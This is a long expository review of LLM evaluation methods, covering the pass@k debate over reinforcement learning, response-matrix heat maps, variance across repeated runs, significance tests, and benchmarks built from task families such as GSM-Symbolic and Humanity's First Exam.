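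*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The mathematics tests used three sizes of Qwen2.5, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B on six sets of problems. Other tests covered programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics problems, the largest base model led its trained version by about nine points with 128 attempts per problem.

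An example with two problems shows how both results can be true. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and the other 2% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero.

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 16% | 45% |
| pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Training nearly triples average accuracy, but the model can no longer solve one of the two problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes existing abilities more dependable while narrowing the range of problems a model can solve. They also found that the trained models' solutions were ones the base models were already likely to produce. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did widen the range.

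A base model might reach correct answers by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning on problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. In a set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with sound reasoning at least once. The trained model also solved 25, 23 of them with sound reasoning. On a harder competition, the base model reasoned soundly at least once on five of six such problems, and the trained model on four of six. These checks suggest that luck was not the main explanation for the correct answers, but they cover only a few problems.

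### Guessing and flawed reasoning

Dragoi and colleagues argued that pass@k gives base models too much credit when there are few possible answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five kinds of problem from OMEGA, a collection of computer-generated mathematics, and tested it on versions that differed from those in training. The table gives the averages for the starting model and for the model trained with GRPO, a common method, and with KL-Cov, a variant intended to keep the model trying different approaches.

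| Model | Average accuracy | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| After GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| After KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

The trained models solved more problems at both thresholds. On the probability problems, the starting model led only with very large numbers of attempts or at thresholds below about 1%, and its coverage fell sharply by a threshold of 2.5%. Guessing could easily produce success rates that low.

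This is a good reason to distrust pass@k on problems with few possible answers, but it doesn't refute the original finding. Yue and colleagues saw the same reversal in programming, where guessing is not a realistic explanation. A 20% threshold also excludes a problem that a model solves 1% of the time, even if every success is genuine. The two groups use different definitions of breadth, and which one is useful depends on whether someone can run hundreds of attempts and identify the successful one.

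*CoT-Pass@k*, another proposed measure, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning behind it are correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) applied it to Qwen2.5-32B and a trained version on five sets of mathematics problems. A smaller language model checked the reasoning in each attempt several times. The researchers also read many of the answers and found that the base model often reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. They concluded that ordinary pass@k hides an improvement in reasoning.

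This is compatible with the earlier hand checks, which tested only whether a model had reasoned correctly at least once. A base model could reach most of its correct answers through faulty reasoning and still produce one sound solution among hundreds of attempts. The newer measure excludes answers reached through faulty reasoning, but its results depend on how well a small model can judge mathematical reasoning.

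### When the curves really cross

Both sides had assumed that the crossing in the published graphs was real. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, tested that assumption. The estimates of pass@k for different values of k come from the same attempts, so they tend to be wrong in the same direction, and separate error bars at each point cannot establish a crossing. Yang instead calculated, for each k,

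D(k) = pass@k after training − pass@k before training,

and estimated a range of plausible values for the whole curve at once. A crossing counted as established only if the range lay entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at a larger one.

Yang applied this test to nine publicly available trained models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used as main examples. With the usual limits on answer length, only one model passed, and only narrowly. None passed after a correction for the number of models tested. The data were too weak to establish the crossings, but they don't rule them out.

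The length limit mattered a great deal. If a model runs out of tokens before giving its answer, the attempt counts as wrong. Base models tend to write longer solutions, so a tight limit lowers their scores more. The table shows the results when Yang gave one small model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, and its base model the same 1,000 problems under three limits.

| Token limit | Base model's attempts cut off | Trained model's attempts cut off | Did the curves cross? |
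|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | No |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | Apparently, but not established |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | Yes |

Part of the trained model's lead under the tight limit came from its shorter answers. The limit also hid the crossing in this case, though Yang found that a tight limit can create a false crossing in other cases.

Yang then assembled 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data and ran each model 128 times per problem with the longest limit. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts. The test did not establish a loss for two models with 7 billion parameters. Training can therefore narrow the set of problems a model solves, but the narrowing doesn't always appear within 128 attempts.

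Yang also found that adding problems makes these comparisons more precise than adding attempts does. With hundreds of attempts, a model solves most of the easier problems, so the result depends on a few hard ones. In a 30-problem competition, missing one problem lowers the score by more than three percentage points.

### Why some problems disappear

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, traces the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves. In GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times, and the training algorithm compares each result with the group's average. If every attempt fails, the results are all the same and the model learns nothing from them. With groups of eight, this usually happens on a problem that the model solves one time in a hundred. Training on other problems still changes the model and can make the correct solution even rarer.

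Zhou tested a remedy called anchoring. The base model first attempts each problem eight times. If it succeeds at least once, training continues as usual. If it never succeeds, training penalizes the new model for moving away from the base model's behavior on that problem. Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B three times with each method and tested it on competition mathematics.

| k | Base model | Ordinary training | Training with anchoring |
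|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 29.0% |
| 4 | 22.4% | 36.8% | 42.9% |
| 16 | 39.2% | 49.6% | 58.0% |
| 64 | 57.8% | 60.8% | 67.9% |
| 256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 73.0% |

The crossing is barely visible here. At k = 256 the base model led the ordinarily trained model by 0.8 points, about the same as the typical variation between training runs. On an easier set of problems, the trained model stayed slightly ahead even at 256 attempts. Anchoring had a clearer benefit, beating ordinary training by 4.6 to 4.8 points at k = 256 in all three comparisons. The anchored model also finished ahead of the base model, so raising average accuracy need not shrink the set of problems a model can solve, at least up to 256 attempts.

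A problem can appear "lost" after training by chance, even if the model is just as likely to solve it as before. Suppose a model solves a problem 0.4% of the time both before and after training, and makes 256 attempts at each stage. There is a 23% chance that it succeeds at least once before training and never after, and an equal chance of the reverse. A study limited to problems the base model had solved at least once would include only the apparent losses. Zhou avoided part of this bias by using one set of base-model attempts to sort problems by difficulty and another to measure performance.

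Yang's results suggest that the losses are more selective than Zhou's explanation implies. The base model solved each of two problems from a 2024 mathematics competition in 14 of 128 attempts. A trained version solved the first in 105 of 128 attempts and the second in none. When Yang split the trained model's attempts at the first problem into two halves, it had succeeded in 53 of 64 and 52 of 64. Chance could not produce such a large and repeatable difference between the problems, so training had affected two equally hard problems in opposite ways.

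This spread alone can lower pass@k. If a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and training doubles the rate on one and reduces the other to zero, average accuracy stays at 1% but pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%. Doubling the first rate adds little because 256 attempts were already likely to include a success, while after training the model never solves the second problem.

On average, the models Yang tested improved on hard problems. The loss at large k came from the 2% to 3% of problems that the base model could solve and the trained model apparently could not. On these, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer, which was often the base model's most common mistake. More than 99% of the attempts ended normally, so the length limit did not cause these failures. Even when Yang started the trained model with up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, it failed on most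 of these problems.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a base model will always overtake its trained version if k is large enough. The crucial assumption is that training lowers the model's chance of solving the hardest problems, which decide the result at large k. The curves crossed in all 400 simulations where this was true, and in none of the 400 where the model kept another good route to a solution on those problems. The title's claim that every gain brings a loss therefore holds for individual problems in this model of training, but not necessarily for a whole benchmark.

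Yang trained several versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and tested them on 3,000 new problems, allowing up to 4,096 attempts at each, far more than usual. All four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind. A version trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions, stayed ahead throughout. This fits the earlier finding that distillation can widen a model's range, since in both cases the model is trained on solutions it did not produce.

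The GRPO versions were still the better choice for someone who can make only a few dozen attempts at each problem. The experiments in this dispute used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, mainly on mathematics, so they provide little evidence about how wide a range of problems the leading models of late 2026 can solve.

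## How success on each task is charted and read

The common charts of success on each task all start from the response matrix, a table of models against tasks with a result in each cell. Researchers chart the matrix because it soon becomes too large to read as numbers.

### The response matrix as a heat map

A heat map shows each result as a color. Researchers usually sort it so that the strongest models and the easiest tasks meet in one corner. If the order of task difficulty were the same for every model, a clean, staircase-shaped boundary would separate successes from failures. Real maps are speckled, partly because of noise and partly because models differ in which tasks they are good at. Those differences between models were the largest source of variation on CoworkerBench.

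Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam* shows a map of this kind for a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions. The matrix covers 19 models and 1,792 of the questions, but only 39% of its cells hold a result. The map shows 57 questions, spread across the range of difficulty, because squares for all the questions would be too small to see.

*Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, November 2026) includes a complete matrix of results for 27 models on TAE-Bench. The benchmark's 191 tasks, such as checking an expense claim against receipts and a policy document, require the use of tools. Each model attempted each task once, giving 5,157 runs. All 27 models solved the same 18 tasks and failed the same seven, and results on the other 166 were mixed.

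Sorting makes even random data look ordered. Suppose 20 identical models attempt 100 equally hard tasks, with a 50% chance of success each time. By luck, a few tasks will have 15 successes and a few will have five. After sorting, roughly 63% of the cells in the quarter with the "strong" models and "easy" tasks will be successes, compared with 37% in the opposite quarter. An evaluator with repeated runs can test for this by using half of the runs to sort the map and the other half to color it. A purely random gradient will then disappear.

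The order of tasks in the TAE-Bench map mostly reflects real differences in difficulty. The models succeeded on about 66% of runs, so if the tasks had been equally hard, there would almost certainly have been no task that all 27 models solved or all 27 failed.

### What one run per task hides

A map based on single runs gives the same color to a task that a model always solves and one that it solved by luck. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (October 2026), Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues measured how much this matters by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt 87 tasks five times each. The tasks came from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional assignments scored from 0 to 1. Sonnet passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time. About 84 of the 435 runs passed, and 60 of those were on the 12 tasks it always passed. On the 12 it passed only some of the time, it succeeded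 in about two runs in five.

The researchers compared the repe runs of each task with the score already on record for it. On 22 tasks, the repeat runs did not all fall into the same category of pass, partial credit or fail, and the average did not show this inconsistency.

| Result on record | Tasks with varying repeats | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 5 | −0.31 |
| Partial credit | 9 | −0.25 |
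| Fail | 8 | +0.48 |

The changes on these 22 tasks add up to only 0.04 points, or less than 0.001 per task when averaged over the whole set. Chance explains the direction of the changes in the top and bottom rows. When a task's outcome is uncertain, a recorded pass was partly luck, so repeats can only match it or do worse, while repeats of a recorded failure can only match it or do better.

Five repeats were not enough to settle which tasks were unstable. Results varied on 25.3% of the 87 tasks, but when the researchers repeated 50 of those tasks in a second round, results varied on 46.0%. If the 50 had been chosen at random, about 13 would be expected to be unstable, but 23 were. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large, so conditions may have changed between the rounds.

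Newer models show the same instability. Sediqin and colleagues also examined five public runs per task on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 43 tasks on its first run but failed 21 of them at least once in the next four. Across all five agents, 68 of 180 first-run passes were followed by at least one failure.

### The histogram of successes per task

With several runs per task, an evaluator can count how many tasks had no successes, one success, two, and so on. The table shows the expected histogram for each of the three imaginary models that average 50%, with 100 tasks and five runs per task. Model A's result is uncertain on every task, Model B's on none, and Model C's on 40%.

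| Successes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | 16 | 31 | 31 | 16 | 3 |
| Model B | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Model C | 31 | 6 | 13 | 13 | 6 | 31 |

The three shapes, a central hump, two spikes and a shallow U, are easy to tell apart. Most real histograms of strong models resemble the U. *CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that repair software by editing its code and operating it on screen. GPT-6 Astra attempted 36 web tasks three times each. It solved 22 tasks every time, nine never, and only five once or twice.

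The number of tasks in the middle, where results are mixed, depends on the number of runs. If a model's success rate on a task is p, the chance that n runs include both a success and a failure is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. The next table shows how many of 100 tasks with the same success rate will have mixed results on average.

| Success rate on every task | Three runs | Five runs | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
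| 50% | 75 | 94 | 99.8 |
| 80% | 48 | 67 | 89 |
| 90% | 27 | 41 | 65 |
| 99% | 3 | 5 | 10 |

A model with a 90% chance of passing each run can be expected to have both passes and failures on about 27 of 100 tasks after three runs per task, and on about 65 after ten, though the model is the same. Histograms with different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent built on GPT-5 passed all three runs on 45% of desktop tasks but all ten on only about 36%.

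A histogram also doesn't show the order of the runs, so it can hide a change in conditions. Wang and colleagues had three models attempt 29 game-repair tasks three times each, and all three models did much worse on the first attempt.

| Model | Tasks solved on first attempt | Average on second and third attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 7.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5 | 9.5 |

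If attempt order made no difference, each model would have had a first attempt this weak only about 1% to 3% of the time. Something probably changed after the first round, so part of the apparent inconsistency may have come from the test set-up. The web tasks show no such pattern.

### The Cover@τ curve and the performance profile

The Cover@τ curve shows the share of tasks with a success rate of at least τ, calculated by adding up the histogram from the right. With three runs per task, the curve has only three steps. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both averaged 52.8% on the 36 web tasks.

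| Threshold τ | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0, up to 1/3 | 58.3% | 61.1% |
| Above 1/3, up to 2/3 | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Above 2/3 | 44.4% | 41.7% |

The curves for Fable and Sol cross, but each gap between them is a single task out of 36. That is far too little to conclude that Fable has greater breadth and Sol greater consistency. Drawing a smooth line through the steps would make the difference look better supported than it is.

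Running each task only a few times also makes a model's success rates look more varied across tasks than they are. Model A's true curve stays at 100% up to τ = 0.5 and then drops straight to zero. With five runs per task, the measured curve averages 97% at a threshold of 0.2, 81% at 0.4, 50% at 0.6, 19% at 0.8 and 3% at 1. A reader would probably take this slope as a sign of a mixture of easy and hard tasks, even though every task is equally hard for the model.

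A precursor of the curve is the performance profile, which Elizabeth Dolan and Jorge Moré proposed in 2002 for comparing optimization programs. For each problem, they divided a program's running time by that of the fastest program. A program that needs 20 seconds where the fastest needs 10 has a ratio of 2. The profile shows the share of problems on which a program's ratio is at most τ. Because the ratios depend on the fastest program, adding a new competitor can change every curve and reverse the order of two older programs. Cover@τ avoids this problem because a model's success rate on a task does not depend on which other models the evaluator tested.

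### One model against another

A scatter plot shows whether two models succeed on the same tasks. Each point is a task, with one model's success rate on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. The models succeed equally often on tasks along the diagonal, and one succeeds much more often than the other on tasks near the top left or bottom right corner.

With a single run per task, every point lies in one of the four corners. Qwen3.8-Max and Hunyuan hy4 each solved 136 tasks on TAE-Bench, and Liu and colleagues report that 117 of these were the same. Each model therefore solved 19 tasks that the other failed, and both failed 36. The models differed on 38 tasks, or 20% of the benchmark. Two runs of the same model disagreed about as often on CoworkerBench, so these differences may not reflect different skills. Only repeated runs could show how much of the difference is real.

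When runs are repeated, many points on the chart overlap. With three runs per model, there are only 16 possible positions, so a chart of 200 tasks may seem to contain only a dozen tasks. Printing the number of tasks at each position or moving each point slightly at random solves this.

Even if a model were compared with itself, the points would scatter widely around the diagonal. If its success rate on a task is 50%, two sets of three runs will have different numbers of successes 69% of the time. The points farthest from the diagonal attract the most attention, but they are also the most likely to be there partly by chance. A researcher should rerun a task before trying to explain why its point is so far from the diagonal.

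### Success against task length

The best-known chart of this kind comes from METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* plots more than a hundred software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. For most tasks, METR paid people to do the work and took the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. An agent attempts each task six times, and the color of the task's point shows the agent's success rate.

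METR then fits a logistic curve, which estimates the chance of success for a task of any length. If t is the length and h is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, it has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β determines how steeply the curve falls. METR calls h the model's 50% time horizon.

GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of that length, METR places it "somewhere in between" Model A, which solves each task half the time, and Model B, which solves half of the tasks every time. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

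GPT-5 is therefore close to Model C, and a user would learn a lot from one trial run. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on average on the mixed third, then once it has completed a task of this length, it will complete that task again at least 83% of the time. The curve gives 50% for the same task because it uses only the length. The true figure is probably a little lower than 83%, because METR counts six successes in six runs as "every time", and a task with a 90% success rate would meet that standard 53% of the time.

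The thirds also show how much a task's difficulty depends on things other than its length. Two tasks that both take a person two hours can have success rates of 0% and 100%, and the curve passes between them without fitting either. The curve is also unreliable where there are few tasks. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and it reports no 99% horizon.

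### Testing a change task by task

A developer who changes a model or its instructions wants to know whether the differences on a chart could be due to chance. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used two standard tests for this in April 2026. They ran agents three times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work. They suspected that vague instructions caused some of the inconsistency between runs, so they rewrote the instructions to state what the automatic check required and ran the agents again.

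The McNemar test looks only at tasks that changed status. A gain is a task that the agent solved on every run after the change but not before, and a loss is the reverse. If the change had no effect, gains and losses should be about equally common. The test calculates

(gains − losses)² / (gains + losses),

and a value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. With 12 gains and 3 losses, the result is 81/15 = 5.4, which is statistically significant. With 30 gains and 21 losses, the net gain is still nine, but the result is only 81/51 = 1.6.

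The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also counts partial progress. For each task, it takes the change in the number of successes, leaves out the zeros and ranks the rest by size, ignoring sign. Suppose five tasks changed, by +1, +1, +1, −1 and +2. The four changes of size 1 share ranks 1 to 4, so each gets the average, 2.5, and the change of size 2 gets rank 5. The ranks of the positive changes add up to 12.5 out of 15. If each change were equally likely to be positive or negative, a total at least that high would occur in 5 of 32 cases, so this would be weak evidence of improvement.

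The table shows the effect of the clearer instructions. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Model | Average accuracy | Solved in all three runs | Gains minus losses (McNemar) | Average change in successes per task (Wilcoxon) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% → 68.1% | 45.4% → 57.6% | 48* | 0.327* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% → 73.1% | 61.2% → 67.3% | 22* | 0.089 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% → 55.5% | 35.7% → 38.2% | 9 | 0.141* |

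The McNemar and Wilcoxon tests disagree about both Claude and Kimi, but in opposite directions. The McNemar test counts only whether a task succeeded all three times, while the Wilcoxon test takes into account how much the number of successes changed. A task that goes from two successes to three therefore counts fully in the McNemar test but is only a small change in the Wilcoxon test, while one that goes from zero to two is a large change in the Wilcoxon test and doesn't count in the McNemar test. Claude succeeded all three times on more tasks, while Kimi had more successes overall but few extra tasks with three successes. A company that needs a task to work every time would give more weight to the McNemar result.

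Kimi's net gain of nine tasks also includes losses. For a net gain of nine not to be significant, at least 23 tasks must have changed status, with at least 16 gains and seven losses. Some of these changes were probably noise. A task with a steady 80% success rate has a 51% chance of success in all three runs, so its status will differ between two sets of three runs about half the time.

The tests apply to the benchmark as a whole and cannot show that a particular task changed. Even a change from zero successes in three runs to three in three is weak evidence, because if six runs include three successes, all three would fall in the same set of three runs by chance 10% of the time. Searching 100 tasks for changes requires a much stricter standard, and a task that went from no successes to all successes would need about eight runs in each set to meet it. A McNemar statistic of zero also does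 not mean that two models solve the same tasks. The statistic is zero for Qwen3.8-Max and Hunyuan hy4, although each solves 19 tasks that the other does not.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also tested whether removing randomness from the model would help. They set the temperature to zero and made the calculations independent of batch size. Two small models, OpenCUA and UI-TARS, had net gains of about 20 tasks, while a small Qwen model had a net loss of 20. All three still succeeded on some runs and failed on others, presumably because of small differences in the computer environment. In a separate experiment, cosmetic changes to what appeared on the screen gave Claude a net loss of 20 tasks.

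### Empty cells and broken tasks

In Stanford's matrix, 39% of cells have results, an average of about seven of the 19 models per question. Gaps like these can distort the averages and the sorting. Suppose two identical models solve 90% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones. One is tested on 50 of each and scores 50%. The other is tested on 10 easy questions and 40 hard ones and scores 26%. A sorted map would place them far apart. A question tested on only one model must have a solve rate of 0% or 100%, so it would be placed at one edge of the map.

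Two models in Stanford AIMS Lab's list, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking, average exactly zero. Their close relatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, average 16.5% and 24.1%. The list does not give the number of answers behind each average, so the zeros may come from very few questions. A fair comparison uses only questions that both models answered. Wang and colleagues mark gaps on their maps, with gray dashes for untested models. They put question marks on two tasks because Grok 4.6 had one success between them and they could not tell which task it belonged to.

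When every model fails a task, the cause may be a flaw in the task rather than a shared lack of skill. In *ClawBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt 153 everyday tasks on live websites, such as ordering food or applying for a job. Their histogram shows how many models passed each task. Sixty-eight tasks had no passes, and no task was passed by all eight models. If all the tasks had been equally hard and the models' successes unrelated, about 31 tasks would have had no passes.

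Some of the extra failures came from websites that block automated visitors. One task was to apply for an apartment on the property site Zillow, where visitors had to hold down a button to prove they were human. GLM-5 recognized this check but couldn't pass it, and it moved to another property site without applying for anything there. Instacart, Indeed and other sites had similar barriers, and some tasks required a verification code or billing details at the last step. These failures matter to anyone who wants to use an agent on those sites, but they are poor evidence of how well the models plan or read a web page.

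Individual cells can also be wrong even when the totals look right. A judge based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 decided whether each ClawBench run had passed, and Zhang and colleagues checked its verdicts against those of human reviewers. For GPT-5.4, the judge passed 10 of the 153 tasks and the reviewers passed 13. They gave the same verdict on 130 tasks, which means they had no passes in common. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge passed 51 tasks and the reviewers passed 53, with 47 in common.

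Automatic graders make mistakes too. When Sediqin and colleagues reran the graders of Agents' Last Exam on the agents' saved work, two to nine of each agent's 15 to 24 recorded passes failed. They also checked whether the agent had actually worked out its answer, whether its final report was true, and whether the result was stable over five runs. Of 84 recorded passes by five agents, 19 held up under both the regrading and these three checks.

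## Consistency across altered versions of a task

Running one prompt many times shows how consistently a model answers that prompt, but not whether the model has the skill the prompt is meant to test. Suppose a counting task has four equally good versions, and a model always solves three of them and never solves the fourth. Its average over all four is 75%, but an evaluator who uses only one version will measure a success rate of either 100% or 0%, and extra runs will not correct the error. A model may do well on one version because the question appeared in its training data or the wording happens to suit it, and fail another because of a single awkward phrase.

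Evaluators use task families, each made up of a task and altered versions that need the same skill but have different names, numbers, sentence order or images. A model that has the skill should solve them all. The Princeton reliability study, for example, tested agents with reworded instructions.

### School mathematics with new numbers

The method became popular in 2024, when researchers suspected that models had memorized well-known mathematics questions. *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (Srivastava, M B and colleagues, 2024) rewrote 2,060 of the 5,000 problems in the MATH benchmark as short programs that generate new versions. One problem is to find the probability that shuffling the letters of SIXTEEN separates the two E's. The program replaces SIXTEEN with other strings that contain two E's. GPT-4 solved the original but only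 one of three new versions.

A problem counted as solved only if the model got the original and all three new versions right. The researchers defined the "reasoning gap" as the percentage drop from ordinary accuracy to this stricter score, and it ranged from 58% to 80%. The gap compares one success with four, so it can be large even without memorization, which the researchers took it to measure. For example, a model that had memorized nothing and had an independent 70% chance of solving each version would score 70% on the originals and 24% under the stricter rule, a gap of 66%.

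Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, a study from Apple, made 50 versions of each of 100 school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark, giving 50 new sets of 100 problems. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was in the upper part of the range of scores on the new sets. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. One model's best and worst scores on the 50 sets were more than 12 percentage points apart. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 18 points, on average, for a model with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly.

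The study's best-known experiment added an irrelevant clause to math word problems. In one example, Oliver picks kiwis over three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Two models subtracted those five from the total. Scores fell by up to 65% in the experiment. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically.

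Later work has weakened this conclusion. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and analyzed the results with a statistical method that allows for some questions being harder than others in every version. Only eight models scored significantly differently on the new versions. The new versions also contained larger numbers on average, which accounted for the difference in four of them. Because 100 original questions are too few to detect small differences, the other 12 models may also have been affected, but the results don't support a claim about all models.

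*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the irrelevant-clause experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions, so the researchers had Opus write 945 new clauses. Scores fell by almost the same amount as in Apple's experiment. But many of the clauses could reasonably affect the answer, such as one saying that the same bags held 8 kilograms each last season. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 to be irrelevant, and on those questions the models' scores fell by no more than 2 points, which was not statistically significant. When Opus judged the clauses instead, it kept 36% of them, and the result was the same.

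Rewording still affects models' consistency on harder material. *FormInv* (2026) tested nine models on reworded mathematical theorems. On a difficult set, where accuracy ranged from 38% to 81%, every model had an invariance gap (a measure of inconsistency between equivalent wordings) of at least 17%. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini, were the most consistent.

### How Google built Humanity's First Exam

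Humanity's First Exam uses both altered versions and repeated runs of questions that most people find easy. Google released it on November 24, 2026, when Kelly (2026) presented it as a test of reliability in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*.

Kelly and colleagues started from social media posts showing elementary mistakes by new models. They identified 23 skills, such as counting objects, reading text in an image and following unusual formatting rules, and wrote new starting prompts, called seeds, for each skill. Each seed had to test a single skill and be easy to explain and solve, and a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd. At least one of five existing models also had to fail the seed at least once in four runs.

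The team then wrote four variants of each seed, keeping a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it. This produced 315 families of five prompts. Four people tried each seed, and the team dropped 64 families because fewer than three people solved the seed. An audit for ambiguous prompts, wrong reference answers and unfaithful variants removed another 115. Finally, the team dropped one variant from each remaining family, which left 136 families of four prompts, or 544 prompts in all. Of these, 316 include an image.

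In one family, the seed shows words in colored letters and asks for the color of the second letter of each word. The variants ask for the colors of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, every vowel in a phrase, and the second consonant of each word on a whiteboard. The correct answers differ, so a model cannot succeed by repeating one answer. But these changes go well beyond rewording, and the four prompts may not be equally hard, since finding the second consonant probably takes an extra step.

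Each of 18 models answered every prompt six times without tools, for a total of 58,752 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the answers with the reference answers.

### Scoring a family

For each prompt, the six runs give an estimate of pass^4, the chance that four runs all succeed. The score for a family is the product of the four estimates:

family pass^4 = pass^4 (prompt 1) × pass^4 (prompt 2) × pass^4 (prompt 3) × pass^4 (prompt 4).

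This estimates the chance that 16 runs, four on each prompt, all succeed. Family pass@4 is the chance that at least one of the 16 succeeds. The benchmark averages each measure over the 136 families.

| Successes in six runs on each of the four prompts | Family pass^4 | Family pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 6, 6, 6, 5 | 33% | 100% |
| 6, 6, 5, 5 | 11% | 100% |
| 6, 6, 6, 3 | 0% | 100% |
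| 6, 0, 0, 0 | 0% | 100% |

Kelly and colleagues call the difference between family pass@4 and family pass^4 the Family Reliability Gap, and use it to show how often a model that can solve a family fails to solve it reliably. But family pass@4 gives full marks to a model that solves one prompt and never solves the other three, and all 18 models scored at least 98.5% on it. The gap is therefore nearly equal to 100% minus family pass^4. Ordinary pass@4 on single prompts is a better guide to what a model can do. It was 97.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 94.2% for Claude Opus 5.5.

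### Sixteen successes in a row

GPT-6.2 Astra was correct on 97.8% of single runs and got all 16 runs right in 92.4% of families. The figures for Opus 5.5 were 91.2% and 63.0%.

If every run failed independently with the same probability, the chance of 16 successes would be 0.978^16, or about 70%, for Astra and 0.912^16, or about 23%, for Opus. Both models did much better than these rates because their failures cluster. Six failures on one prompt affect only one family, but they could affect six if they were spread across the benchmark.

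Failures can cluster on particular prompts, on particular families of prompts, or on both. Raising the average pass^4 to the fourth power gives the score a model would have if its failures clustered on prompts but not on families. The table compares this score with the measured score and with the score the model would have if all runs were independent.

| Model | Single runs correct | pass^4 on one prompt | 16 successes if all runs were independent | 16 successes if only prompts were independent | Measured family pass^4 |
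|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 65% | 84% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 59% | 84% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 34% | 70% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 23% | 59% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 0.2% | 8% | 18.6% |

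For the leading models, the clustering of failures on particular prompts explains nearly all of the difference. Opus gains 36 points from this clustering and only about 4 more from failures that fall in the same family. The measured score of Flash-Lite, the weakest model, is more than twice what unrelated prompts would give, so its failures are more concentrated in certain families.

### Steady and intermittent failures

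On average across the 18 models, about half of the loss in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model failed on all six runs, and half from prompts with mixed results. Individual models can be far from this average. The published scores determine GPT-6.2 Astra's results exactly. It solved 530 of the 544 prompts on all six runs and failed 11 on all six. It solved one of the remaining three on one run and the other two on five runs each. All of its failures were in 11 of the 136 families.

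Astra is therefore very consistent from run to run, and nearly all of its failures are on prompts where retrying would probably not help. Opus 5.5's scores imply that it failed all six runs on at most 31 prompts and had mixed results on at least 36. Someone using Opus would gain more from a second attempt, if they could tell which answer was right.

### Does a failure mean that a skill is missing?

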